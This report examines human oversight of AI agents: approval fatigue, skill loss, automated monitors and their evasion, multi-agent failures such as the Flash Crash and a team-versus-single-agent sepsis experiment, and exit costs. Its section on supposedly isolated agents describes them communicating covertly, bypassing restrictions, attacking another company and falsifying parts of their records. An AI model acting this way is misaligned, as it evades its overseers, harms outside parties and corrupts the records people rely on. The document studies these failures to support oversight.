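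At these rates, an overseer reviewing the 800 risky actions above would stop about seven of the 16 harmful ones with the short description and about 12 with the best display. An overseer with the best display would also block around 110 legitimate actions a day. Actual results would probably be worse, because overseers who rarely see a harmful request get used to approving.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people to complete six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it failed a visible check, and in two it contained a defect that the checks did not catch. Although the researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions, participants fixed the defect that the checks missed in only 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence at four or five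 out of five. An organisation therefore learns little about whether overseers have caught a defect by asking how confident they are.

A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These groups are small and the tasks varied in difficulty, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

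Encouragingly, participants did better in the second round, after seeing how their earlier solutions had performed. They resolved 18 of 35 silent defects, up from 10 of 36 in the first round. Practice and feedback may both have contributed, and the study's design cannot separate their effects. Beginner programmers resolved 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers 57%, though these groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. These results suggest that overseers need to know the work itself, and that familiarity with the tool does not replace that knowledge.

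*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), cited by Hossain and colleagues, found that an interface that helped people find agents' errors faster also increased their false confidence. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most controlled studies of oversight use artificial tasks, so they are better for comparing designs than for predicting how many errors a particular team will miss.

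### Whether skill fades

The best-known evidence on skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancerous. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. It compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those performed without AI in the three months after. Nineteen experienced doctors carried out the 1,443 procedures.

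Before the centres introduced AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of procedures (226 of 795). Afterwards, when working without it, they found one in 22.4% (145 of 648). The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about 21% of the original rate.

This was an observational study, and other things changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, and the centres performed almost twice as many procedures in the second period. The largest falls occurred at centres with the highest initial rates, which might have fallen back towards the average anyway. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, advised caution about concluding that AI alone was responsible. But the later group included more men, who are more likely to have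 adenomas, and this should have raised the detection rate. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

A later trial found that doctors became neither measurably better nor worse at finding polyps (growths on the bowel wall) after a period of using AI. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after that period, and measured how often they found a polyp of at least five millimetres. For experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after. AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they used it, raising their rate from 31.9% to 39.5%. Their rate then fell to 36.3% without AI, which was no different from the starting rate after adjustment for differences between patients.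 Some of the inexperienced doctors performed few procedures in the final phase, so the trial could have missed a modest change.

The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025) discusses a third study, in which Okumura and colleagues followed doctors at one centre for three years after it adopted AI. The doctors' detection rate without AI did not decline, and those who started with high rates improved. Okumura's team included developers of the software, and Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors may improve over three years regardless of AI.

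The Polish and Norwegian results may both be right. In the Polish study, by Budzyń and colleagues, the doctors were still using AI on other patients, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Doctors who have the software on some days may look less carefully on the days without it, and recover once they stop using it altogether. That would be a lapse of attention rather than a loss of skill, and much easier to reverse.

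None of this is very reassuring for the insurer. A doctor who uses detection software still handles the instrument and examines the bowel, and so keeps practising, but the adjusters no longer settle most claims. Colonoscopy studies cannot show what happens to people who give up a task for years, or to recruits who never learned it. Where people do lose a skill, stopping the agents also means rebuilding it.

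### How the design of agents can weaken oversight

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that current agents make all of these problems worse, and sum up their argument as "oversight degrades the overseer". People who use an agent have to pursue their own goal while approving its actions, checking its accuracy and anticipating what could go wrong. The agent produces plans, tool calls and explanations faster than people can read them, so they fall back on shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will do what its plan describes or that code is correct because it passed its tests. As they do less of the work themselves, they become less able to notice when a shortcut has failed.

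Training could reinforce the problem. Developers often treat users' approval as a sign of success and use it to improve their systems. A tired overseer tends to approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim. If developers train on those approvals, later versions may produce more confident summaries and simpler plans, which encourage people to check even less. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a potential feedback loop but do not show that it has happened in a deployed agent.

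*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used AI classifiers to analyse 1.5 million conversations from one week on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chat service. The classifiers looked for exchanges that could distort users' beliefs, distort their value judgements, or lead them to act against their own values. For each of these three harms, fewer than one conversation in 1,000 showed severe potential. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and under 1% of those about software development. In a separate set of conversations with user feedback, people gave flagged conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, so users may approve of help that weakens their judgement.

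The study covers people using a chatbot, few of whom were overseeing agents. The researchers filtered out purely technical exchanges and rated technical help as harmless on their scale, so they would not have counted a programmer who accepted faulty code without reading it. The low figure for software therefore does not mean that programmers check AI's work well.

Mitchell and colleagues propose six groups of remedies. At the insurer, they might look like this:

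| Remedy | Example |
|---|---|
| Strategic friction | An adjuster writes down a fair payout before seeing the agent's figure |
| Decision design | Adjusters review related payments together and approve only those that need judgement |
| Behavioural monitoring | Managers check whether review times are falling while approval rates stay the same |
| Training and exercises | Adjusters regularly settle claims without AI |
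| Workload and scheduling | Adjusters take breaks and rotate between reviewing and other work |
| Role design | Reviewers have no target for the number of claims they approve |

The paper does not test these remedies together, and some have clear drawbacks. Monitoring reviewers is workplace surveillance, and managers may be tempted to use the data to rate reviewers' performance. Users also tend to dislike systems that make them think harder before accepting an answer.

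The most direct way to check whether overseers can still judge agents' decisions is to plant known errors among them. This takes a fair number of errors, because an overseer who catches 12 out of 20 could plausibly have a true detection rate anywhere from about 40% to 80%. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Telling overseers that some errors are tests may avoid this, though it may also make them more careful than usual. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends also measuring how well people intervene and recover, and how much time and mental effort they need, none of which can be inferred from the presence of an approval button on the screen.

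People might adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Participants in the coding experiment found more defects in the second round, which gives this view some support. But they had just seen how their earlier work turned out, while overseers at work may never learn which bad decisions they approved. Mitchell and colleagues also argue that agents differ from search engines because a search engine returns results for someone to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions and the user is expected to follow its plan as it unfolds.

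A second objection is that better tools and explanations will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but argue that no interface can make up for exhausted reviewers or lost expertise. The approval experiment fits both views. Better displays cut unsafe approvals by more than half, but people using the best display still approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests.

### Handing the checking to AI

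An AI reviewer could read all 20,000 actions without getting tired. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) notes that coding agents on the market already combine standing permission rules with automated review. *Let the Agent Do It?* reports that Anthropic introduced Claude Code's Auto Mode partly to reduce approval fatigue.

Hossain and colleagues tested an automated monitor alongside their displays. The monitor records what an agent does, traces each file back to the data it came from, and compares the result with the user's instructions. It flagged 107 of 120 violations and wrongly flagged five of 120 legitimate actions. When the researchers let it block suspicious actions, one agent did something unauthorised in six of 120 attacks, down from 52, and completed 100 of 120 legitimate tasks, down from 104.

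At those rates, the monitor in the earlier example would raise about 850 alerts a day, of which about 18 would be genuine. One overseer could read all 850 in just over seven hours. Reading the roughly 330 other cases that the monitor could not classify would take nearly three more hours. Automated checking could therefore solve most of the volume problem, at least where a clear rule exists.

The test conditions were favourable, with scripted tasks and complete records. For violations spread over several steps, detection fell from 86% to 64% when the monitor received only part of the record, and to 75% under attacks adapted to evade it. Like other real-time monitoring, the monitor also needs a clear rule to check against, and an instruction such as "pay a fair amount for water damage" requires judgement.

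A language model could attempt that judgement, but it might miss the same problems as the agent. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* cites a test in which automated reviewers missed some cases where agents exceeded their authority under ambiguous instructions. If the reviewer uses the same underlying model as the agent, both may misread a claim in the same way. Using a model from a different supplier should reduce this risk, but a company would have to measure how often the reviewer and the agent make the same mistakes.

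People may also catch different errors than AI does. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three experiments run by a team of agents and a human. The human caught only 12%, 12% and 26% of the errors made by one group of agents, but removing the human would have removed a different kind of check. The agents often diagnosed problems from code and logs, while the human checked whether the results made physical and scientific sense.

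Relying on an AI reviewer also creates a new dependence. Someone has to notice when the reviewer fails, and Bainbridge raised the same question about the alarm. Overseers see only the cases the reviewer flags or cannot settle, so they get the hardest decisions and even less practice with ordinary ones. They also rely on its account of what happened. Hossain and colleagues warn that a confident but incorrect summary could produce the automation bias their display was meant to prevent, and they propose testing whether people notice deliberately wrong summaries. If the company wants people to do the work again, it will have to replace the reviewer as well as the agents.

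It makes sense to automate the checks that need no judgement, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest, and to keep some decisions away from the AI reviewer. Each week, the insurer's adjusters could settle 20 randomly chosen water damage claims using only the files, before looking at the agents' figures. This would keep them in practice, and if the agents were consistently underpaying, the adjusters would probably notice within weeks instead of a year.

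## Tracing the effects of many agents acting on one another

The insurer's adjusters could miss a problem caused by its agents interacting with other companies' agents, even if every payout they checked was fair. Suppose a repair firm's agent raises its next quote by 10% whenever the insurer's agent cuts the last one, and the insurer's agent cuts any quote that is higher than the one before. After the first cut, every new quote is higher than the last, so the insurer's agent cuts it and the repair firm's agent raises the next. After ten rounds the quotes are about 2.6 times the original, and the insurer's finance department can no longer use them to estimate what repairs cost. An inspector who examined either agent alone would find it following a sensible rule, as its owner wanted.

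### Complex interaction and tight coupling

The sociologist Charles Perrow gave the best-known account of failures like this in *Normal Accidents* (1984), a book about nuclear plants and other high-risk technologies. He classified systems by how their parts interact and how tightly they are coupled. Linear interactions follow a familiar and visible sequence, while in complex interactions parts affect each other in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot see or quickly understand. Loosely coupled systems have slack, such as extra time, spare supplies or another way to do the job, and tightly coupled systems have little or none.

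Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable, even if rare, in systems that combine complex interactions with tight coupling, such as nuclear plants. In such an accident, several small failures combine in a way nobody foresaw, and the consequences spread before operators understand what is happening. Extra safety devices can make matters worse because they add parts that can interact with the rest. Dams don't fit this description because their interactions are mostly linear, though they are tightly coupled. Universities have complex interactions, but they are loosely coupled enough that a mistake in one department can usually wait a week to be fixed.

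Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, responded by studying organisations that avoid disasters despite these conditions, such as air traffic control and naval aircraft carriers. Their work suggests that good organisation can keep accidents rare, though a long run without accidents doesn't prove that none will happen. Either way, a manager needs to know how the parts affect one another and how long a fault takes to have consequences.

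AI agents often have both of Perrow's properties, complex interactions and tight coupling. Their designers cannot list every interaction in advance, because the agents choose their own steps and can exchange messages in ordinary language. The agents are also tightly coupled, because they can act on a message within seconds. Managers can loosen the coupling without understanding the interactions any better. For example, if an insurer sent payments the next morning instead of immediately, its staff would have a night to catch a fault.

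### Counting agents and counting links

A group of n agents can form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 10 agents can form 45 pairs and 1,000 agents can form 499,500. Testing each of the 499,500 pairs for an hour, one after another, would take 57 years. But most agents never deal with most others. If each of the 1,000 agents deals with only five others, there are 2,500 pairs to test, which would take about 104 days.

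How those links are arranged matters more than the number of agents. Suppose the agents work in closed groups of six, and each deals only with the other five in its group. A fault can then reach at most six agents. If the same number of links joins agents at random across all the groups, a fault can reach five others in one step, 25 in two, 105 in three and 425 in four. If one central agent gives work to all the others, there are only 999 links, but a fault in the central agent can reach all the others in one step.

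Testing pairs will also miss effects that arise only when three agents interact, and 1,000 agents can form about 166 million groups of three. The test budget is therefore best spent on links that many decisions pass through. To find them, the insurer needs a map of which agents call which others, which it can draw from its inventory and logs.

A map of messages still leaves out agents that never communicate but respond to the same thing. If nine agents each toss a coin to choose between two services, they will usually split fairly evenly. If all nine see the same toss, they will all choose the same service, although each agent still picks each service half the time. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports a similar experiment with groups of nine agents. For two of the models, agents received the same set of numbers overall and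 chose each service at nearly the same rate whether or not members of a group shared a number, but the groups' results differed markedly. Agents built on the same underlying model, or reading the same data feed, could similarly end up making the same choices at the same time.

### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

The best-documented case of automated systems producing a result nobody wanted comes from US financial markets and involved trading programs far simpler than today's agents. The US securities and futures regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, reconstructed it in a joint staff report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). The main contract involved was the E-mini, a future that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies.

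1. By 2:30 p.m., fears about European government debt had already driven share prices down. Standing offers to buy E-minis had fallen from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion.
2. At 2:32, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to account for 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, and took no account of price or time. In an earlier sale, the company had needed more than five hours to sell that many.
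3. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell very rapidly, took up many of the contracts. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of them to reduce their holdings. All this trading raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster. The price fell about 3% in four minutes.
4. Other traders bought the cheap E-minis and sold shares at the same time, which spread the fall to the stock market.
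5. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts, largely with one another, while adding only about 200 to their holdings. Offers to buy fell to less than 1% of the morning's level, and the price dropped another 1.7%.
6. At 2:45:28, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise. The fund's program went on selling until about 2:51, into a rising market.

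The program treated high volume as a sign that the market could absorb more sales. Much of that volume came from other programs trading the same contracts among themselves, partly in response to the first program's selling.

Watching each trader for unusual behaviour might not have helped. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, examined every E-mini transaction on that day and the three days before, and found that the most active high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern when prices fell. These traders and the slower market makers never held more than 6,000 contracts between them, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000, but a regulator could have learned this only by comparing the two figures.

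For a few minutes, nobody had effective control of the price. No person could have diagnosed the problem in time, but the exchange stopped the fall with a rule that people had written beforehand, which worked without a diagnosis. Under this rule, according to Kirilenko and colleagues, trading pauses if a chain of automatic orders would push the price outside a set range. Traders can still enter, change and cancel orders during the pause, and an auction then sets the price at which trading restarts. The pause gave buyers time to return. The regulators took nearly five months to publish their explanation of the fall, and researchers later disputed details of it, including how the fund's program had placed its orders.

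Individual shares had a second crisis just as the E-mini began to recover. The sudden fall triggered many trading firms' own automatic pauses. While staff checked the data and their firms' exposure to risk, some firms reduced their offers and a significant number withdrew from the market. Orders then met placeholder quotes that nobody had expected to use, so some shares traded for a penny and others for $100,000. Most prices were back to normal by about 3 p.m. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from their earlier level.

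The exchange's pause ended the fall in the E-mini because it stopped everyone at once and gave them a common way to restart. In the share market, firms paused one by one, which deepened the fall there because each departure left fewer buyers for those that remained.

### What experiments with AI agents have found

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divides failures in groups of agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Agents miscoordinate when their goals are compatible but they fail to work together, conflict when their goals differ, and collude when they cooperate in ways people do not want. Two experiments from late 2026 mostly concern miscoordination, and both compared a group of agents with a single agent doing the same work.

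Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked agents to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. The agents could not meet both goals with the available data, so they had to choose how much safety to give up. Either a single agent did all the work, or a manager agent divided it among eight programmer agents. The researchers tested five of Anthropic's Claude models, running each about 30 times in each arrangement.

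With the most capable model, Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower when a team built the software than when a single agent did. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and five or less for the remaining two. But when the task was to build a news recommender that limited misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, and the others had gaps of 12 to 17. So a good result from one agent, or from a team on a different task, does not predict how a team of the same agents will behave.

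The researchers attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to someone else. They used another AI model to search the records of each run for signs that any agent had tested the finished software, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Teams did all of this less often than single agents. Across the five models, single agents scored an average of 24 points higher than teams, but only 4 points higher after the researchers adjusted for these behaviours. This explanation fit the recommender results less well, because the behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap with only one model.

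Each programmer kept to its assigned task, which is usually what an agent's owner wants. An agent that rewrote other agents' work whenever it saw fit would also be hard to control. Neither having agents review one another's work nor giving them a group chat reliably closed the gap. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements for the whole system and give one agent the responsibility and authority to meet them. The study covers one company's models, and its tasks forced a choice between safety and savings, so the gap may be larger or smaller in ordinary work.

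In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied agents that serve different people, as the insurer's and the repair firms' agents do. They built 77 scenarios in which users compete for something limited: a computing budget, a clinic's appointments, a group order or booking, or time to release software. Either one coordinator served all the users or each user had a separate agent.

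In the computing scenarios, teams of Anthropic's Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the value of the best possible plan, compared with 64% for a coordinator using the same model. When the teams could not communicate, they achieved 7%. Larger teams also had more idle members. The share of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol agents that took any action fell from 82% in teams of four to 25% in teams of sixteen, so a pilot with four agents would have given a misleading picture of how sixteen would behave.

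In the group orders and bookings, one user made a request, such as to eat early because of a medicine. In at least 94% of cases, the request was sent to the agent that would place the order, but that agent had the message in its input when it ordered in only 47% to 67% of cases. A log showing that the message was sent would therefore be poor evidence that the agent used it.

Which remedy worked depended on the setting. Adding a lead agent helped with the computing budget, but letting only a lead place the group order did about as well as trying again. When the researchers reran failed orders with Opus 5, 46% succeeded without any change and 73% when the platform blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. At the clinic, better instructions raised the Opus 5 teams' success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%. Separate agents do not have to do worse, but someone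 has to find out what is going wrong in each case. Paliskara and colleagues point out that a team lead may not be available when agents from different owners meet.

### Agents that were supposed to be isolated

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 began among tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI was running on a difficult cybersecurity test and had meant to keep apart. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the agents for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they report that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to communicate and had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents took part in the attack.

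The agents bypassed restrictions and attacked another company, so this was mainly an active loss of control. The incident also shows that a single agent's record may explain little of what happened. One agent coordinated much of the work, and the agents it instructed often passed tasks on. Records from a random sample of 30 agents showed that nine had received work traceable to that coordinator. The group reached milestones that no member could have reached alone, partly because some agents risked failing their own task to obtain information for the others.

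People at OpenAI saw parts of this but not the whole. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May. In early July, heavy agent activity brought down an internal system. The leaders who handled that incident did not know about the message board or did not understand the messages' significance. Their staff rebuilt the system, which happened to erase the messages, and testing resumed. By 8 July the agents had a new message board. A security alert on 19 July led to the investigation that connected these events.

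Wijk and colleagues struggled to read the agents' records even after obtaining them. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and had records from about 1,300 agents. Many of the records were extremely long, and the investigators had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the records examined. The investigation covered mainly one week, and its data lacked a small part of the relevant activity.

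### Testing for effects between agents

To look for such effects before they do damage, an organisation can simulate the whole system, release it in stages or deliberately introduce faults.

In a simulation, the insurer would run copies of its agents on invented claims, along with stand-ins for the repair firms' agents. It should also run a single agent on the same work, as in the two experiments, to tell whether a poor result comes from the agents themselves or from their interaction. It should look at the worst runs as well as the average. The runaway quotes would probably appear within a few simulated weeks if the stand-ins followed the same rules as the real agents. They may not, because the insurer cannot see other companies' instructions, and those instructions can change overnight.

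Finding rare failures takes long simulations. If a harmful interaction happens on one day in 1,000, a 100-day simulation has less than a 10% chance of showing it, and the insurer would need to simulate about 3,000 days for a 95% chance. That can take a lot of time and computation. Paliskara and colleagues estimate that running 74 of their scenarios once in every arrangement takes about 370 hours if the runs are done one after another, and uses 5.4 billion tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process.

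In a staged release, agents deal with real counterparts instead of stand-ins. The insurer might give agents 1% of claims, then 10%, then half, and check for changes in costs, complaints and appeals before each increase. This works well for finding faults in a single agent but poorly for finding faults that arise between agents. If the insurer and the repair firms each hand 10% of their dealings to agents at random, only 1% of dealings have an agent on both sides. At 50% each, 25% do. A fivefold increase in the agents' share therefore multiplies the contact between them by 25, so problems may appear late and grow quickly. The insurer should increase the share in small steps and keep monitoring after the last one.

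Fault injection means deliberately causing a failure to see how far it spreads. Engineers might insert a false invoice, delay a reply or switch off the surveyor-booking agent, preferably in a copy of the system. They would then record how many agents acted on the fault, how long it took someone to notice, and how soon an agent did something irreversible. If a false invoice leads to a payment in two minutes and the duty manager needs 15 minutes to respond, they cannot prevent the loss, so the insurer would have to delay payments or install an automatic stop.

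Engineers can only inject faults they have thought of, but the accidents Perrow describes come from combinations nobody expected. A list of 50 possible faults contains 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three. Testing random combinations will reveal some problems that engineers would never have looked for, but no test programme will cover every combination.

### Limiting how far a fault can spread

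Because testing will miss some failures, organisations also need limits that work on failures of unknown cause.

A rate limit caps what agents can do in a given time. If the insurer's agents could pay out no more than £300,000 an hour, and staff needed 20 minutes to respond to an alarm, the agents could pay out at most £100,000 in that time. The cap should apply to all the agents together, since 1,000 agents that each stay within a modest limit can still empty an account. It also has to be independent of the agents' own activity. The mutual fund's program was limited to 9% of trading volume, but that limit rose as other programs traded more. After a storm, however, a fixed cap would delay the insurer's payments to people with flooded homes.

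Automatic pauses stop activity when a measurement crosses a threshold. Their designers have to decide what triggers the pause, whom it stops and how work restarts. After the Flash Crash, the SEC and the exchanges introduced a rule across all US markets that stopped trading in a share for five minutes if its price changed by 10% within five minutes. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, a later advisory committee thought the five-second pause in futures had worked well but might be too short after major news.

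Pauses are harder to arrange among companies' agents because there is usually no central exchange. If the insurer pauses alone, the repair firms' agents may keep resending their invoices, and the backlog could overload the claims agents when they restart. The companies could agree beforehand on a signal for all agents to hold their requests and on an order for clearing the backlog. Pauses also don't stop slow harm. The insurer's underpayments continued for a year without any sudden change that could have triggered a pause.

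Separation stops a fault in one part of a system from spreading to the others. The insurer could give its water-damage agents and its theft agents separate accounts, data and spending limits, and run the two groups on models from different suppliers. It also needs to examine the services that both groups use, since OpenAI's agents communicated through a shared service meant to supply software. Rebuilding that service did not keep the agents apart for long, so separation needs regular testing, particularly if the agents have a reason to get round it.

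Separating agents can also cut off information they need. Agents that could not communicate did very badly with the shared computing budget. But at the clinic, all the agents could read the same calendar and patient notes, and for four of the five models, those that could not communicate did at least as well as those that exchanged messages. The insurer could therefore try replacing open conversation between agents with a shared record that people can also read. That would make interactions easier to trace, although a wrong entry could mislead every agent at once.

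Each of these limits is another part of the system, so Perrow's warning about safety devices applies to them. The trading firms' own pauses were sensible precautions that made the second crisis worse. The insurer should include its limits in the simulations and trigger several at once to see what they do together.

### Whether people need to understand the whole

People already govern many things that nobody fully understands. No official could explain every trade on a stock exchange, and no chief executive of a large company knows what every employee is doing. Officials and executives watch overall figures, such as prices and profits, and adjust things that affect everyone, such as interest rates and budgets. If that counts as control, it seems unfair to demand that someone trace every interaction between AI agents.

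The objection is largely right about explanation, since the exchange regained control on 6 May without knowing the cause. But it had the advantage of measuring the harm directly, because the harm was a fall in a public price that changed by the second. It could also stop trading faster than the price was falling, and the exchanges could cancel the worst trades afterwards.

The insurer lacks the first of these advantages. If its agents overpay simple theft claims and underpay for water damage, the average payout can look normal while thousands of customers lose money. Where individuals have a right to fair treatment, someone has to look beyond totals and examine individual decisions, or give people a workable way to appeal. Checking totals is also a poor safeguard against actions that nobody can undo. OpenAI could stop its agents in July, but by then they had broken into another company's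 systems.

Markets and companies also depend on human traits that agents may not share. People work slowly enough for others to intervene, they can be held personally liable, and they tend to make different mistakes. Thousands of agents that run on the same few models may make the same mistake at once. But as the clinic experiment showed, people can copy agents, test them in simulations and change all their instructions in an afternoon, which no regulator can do with traders. Human institutions also set only a modest standard, since psychologists first studied diffusion of responsibility in people.

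How much people can rely on totals also depends on whether anyone can act on them. Within one company, the owner can pause or change every agent. Reid and colleagues explain that companies lose this control once their agents deal with other organisations' agents, and then have to rely on shared rules. Only a court or a government could act on all the landlords who used the same rent-setting software. On the open internet, perhaps nobody has that power, and a company can only limit its own agents' spending and permissions, or withdraw them.

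## Estimating what it would cost to stop using an agent

A company can stop using its own agents without anyone else's agreement, but the disruption may be too great for it to do so. If the insurer stopped its claims agents for five seconds, as the Chicago exchange stopped E-mini trading, nobody would notice, but a month-long stop would leave thousands of customers waiting for money to repair their homes. The off switch would work in both cases, so testing it would not reveal how much disruption a long stop would cause.

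The exit cost of an agent is everything a company loses or spends when it stops using it, including the cost of rebuilding people's ability to do the agent's work. If stopping would cost more than the harm it would prevent, managers will probably keep using the agent.

### Switching and full withdrawal

Switching means replacing one AI system with another, while full withdrawal means returning the task to people or to simpler software. Switching helps if a supplier raises its prices, retires a model or sells agents with a fault that other suppliers' agents don't share. It doesn't help if every available agent makes the same mistake, or if the company decides that people should do the work. For the insurer, the two would involve different costs:

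| Part of exit cost | Switching to another supplier's agents | Returning claims to people |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding workflows | Connect the new agents to the claims database, the bank and the repair firms | Write a manual procedure and persuade repair firms to send readable invoices |
| Recertification | Test and approve the new agents for the same decisions | Approve the procedure and check adjusters' qualifications |
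| Lost data and customisation | Rewrite instructions and examples tuned to the old agents | Turn case notes meant for software into files that people can use |
| Staff | Teach overseers the new agents' weaknesses | Hire and train adjusters |
| Lost output | Work more slowly while both systems run side by side | Build up a backlog until there are enough adjusters |

Lost output can be large even if hiring goes well. Suppose the insurer turns its agents off when its remaining adjusters can settle only a tenth of its claims, and hiring raises that share steadily to 100% over a year. Over that year, the insurer will fail to settle 45% of the claims it receives, or more than five months' worth. Hiring will be harder if every insurer has let its adjusters go, because there will be few to rehire at any salary.

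### How much harm a company will tolerate

A simple estimate of the exit cost is E = B + M×T, where B is the cost of rebuilding, M is the extra loss in each month of the change, and T is the number of months the change takes. The figures below are invented.

Suppose a company's agents save it $0.3 million a month. Soon after it adopts them, rebuilding would cost $0.6 million, and the company would lose an extra $0.15 million a month during the six-month change, so E is $1.5 million. Eighteen months later, most of the experienced staff have left. Rebuilding would now cost $2.4 million, and the company would lose an extra $0.3 million a month during a year-long change, so E is $6 million.

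If the company withdraws, it also gives up its monthly saving, s, for the N months its managers consider. Withdrawing therefore pays only if the agents' monthly harm exceeds s + E/N.

| Exit cost | Threshold over 12 months | Over 24 months | Over 60 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.5 million | $0.43 million | $0.36 million | $0.33 million |
| $6 million | $0.80 million | $0.55 million | $0.40 million |

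A company that had never used these agents would reject them if it expected them to do more than $0.3 million of harm a month. A company that already used them, faced an exit cost of $6 million and planned 24 months ahead would keep them even if they did $0.5 million of harm a month, because its losses over that period would be less than the cost of leaving. Managers will tolerate more harm as dependence grows, particularly if they look only a year ahead.

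In the model, the harm stops as soon as the company decides to withdraw. If the agents have to keep running while people rebuild the old system, the company has fewer months to recover the exit cost, and the threshold becomes s + E/(N − T). Over 24 months, this raises the threshold in the $6 million case from $0.55 million to $0.8 million.

Managers also tend to count only the harm that their own company bears. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) shows that companies which bear only a fraction of the harm from their AI systems will put too little effort into checking them, and that this effort falls to zero as the fraction approaches zero. Similarly, a company that bears a quarter of the harm would tolerate four times as much as one that bears all of it, or $2.2 million a month with an exit cost of $6 million over 24 months. The insurer's underpayments saved it money until customers complained.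 The threshold predicts how much harm managers will tolerate rather than how much they should, because some harms, such as wrongly refusing people medical care, may be unacceptable at any price.

A company should estimate this cost separately for each task, since it may be able to afford to take back some tasks from the agent but not all of them.

### How dependence builds

Economists have studied a similar process called lock-in. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) showed that if technologies improve as more people adopt them, chance events can commit an economy to one that may not be the best.

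*Path Dependence*, Puffert's encyclopedia article on economic history, describes simple versions of Arthur's model. In one, half the adopters start with a payoff of 10 from technique A and 8 from technique B, and the other half start with the reverse. Every ten adoptions of a technique raise its payoff by 1 for everyone. At first, people choose whichever they prefer. But once A is more than 20 adoptions ahead, even people who initially preferred B do better with A, so everyone chooses A from then on.

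In another version, everyone's payoff starts at 10 for A and 4 for B, but B's payoff rises by 3 for every ten people who adopt it. The first adopter chooses A, and so does everyone after that, because B's payoff stays at 4 while nobody adopts it. After 90 adoptions, A gives the next adopter 19, but B would have given 31 if the first 90 had chosen it instead.

Small incentives cannot undo lock-in. An earlier version of the paper, Arthur's *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), gives the example of an island where all the drivers have settled on one side of the road, and a small payment would not get one of them to switch. In the first model, someone who prefers B needs a subsidy of more than 2 to choose it when A has 80 adoptions and B has 40, and more than 14 when A has 200.

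According to Puffert, the economic historian Paul David listed three conditions that produce lock-in, and the insurer meets all of them. First, the parts of the system have to fit together, as the invoices and the software that reads them do. Second, the system becomes more useful as others join, as the insurer's agents do when another repair firm adopts agents. Third, people have made investments that are hard to reverse, including in skills. The insurer's staff have learned to supervise agents, and few can still settle claims themselves.

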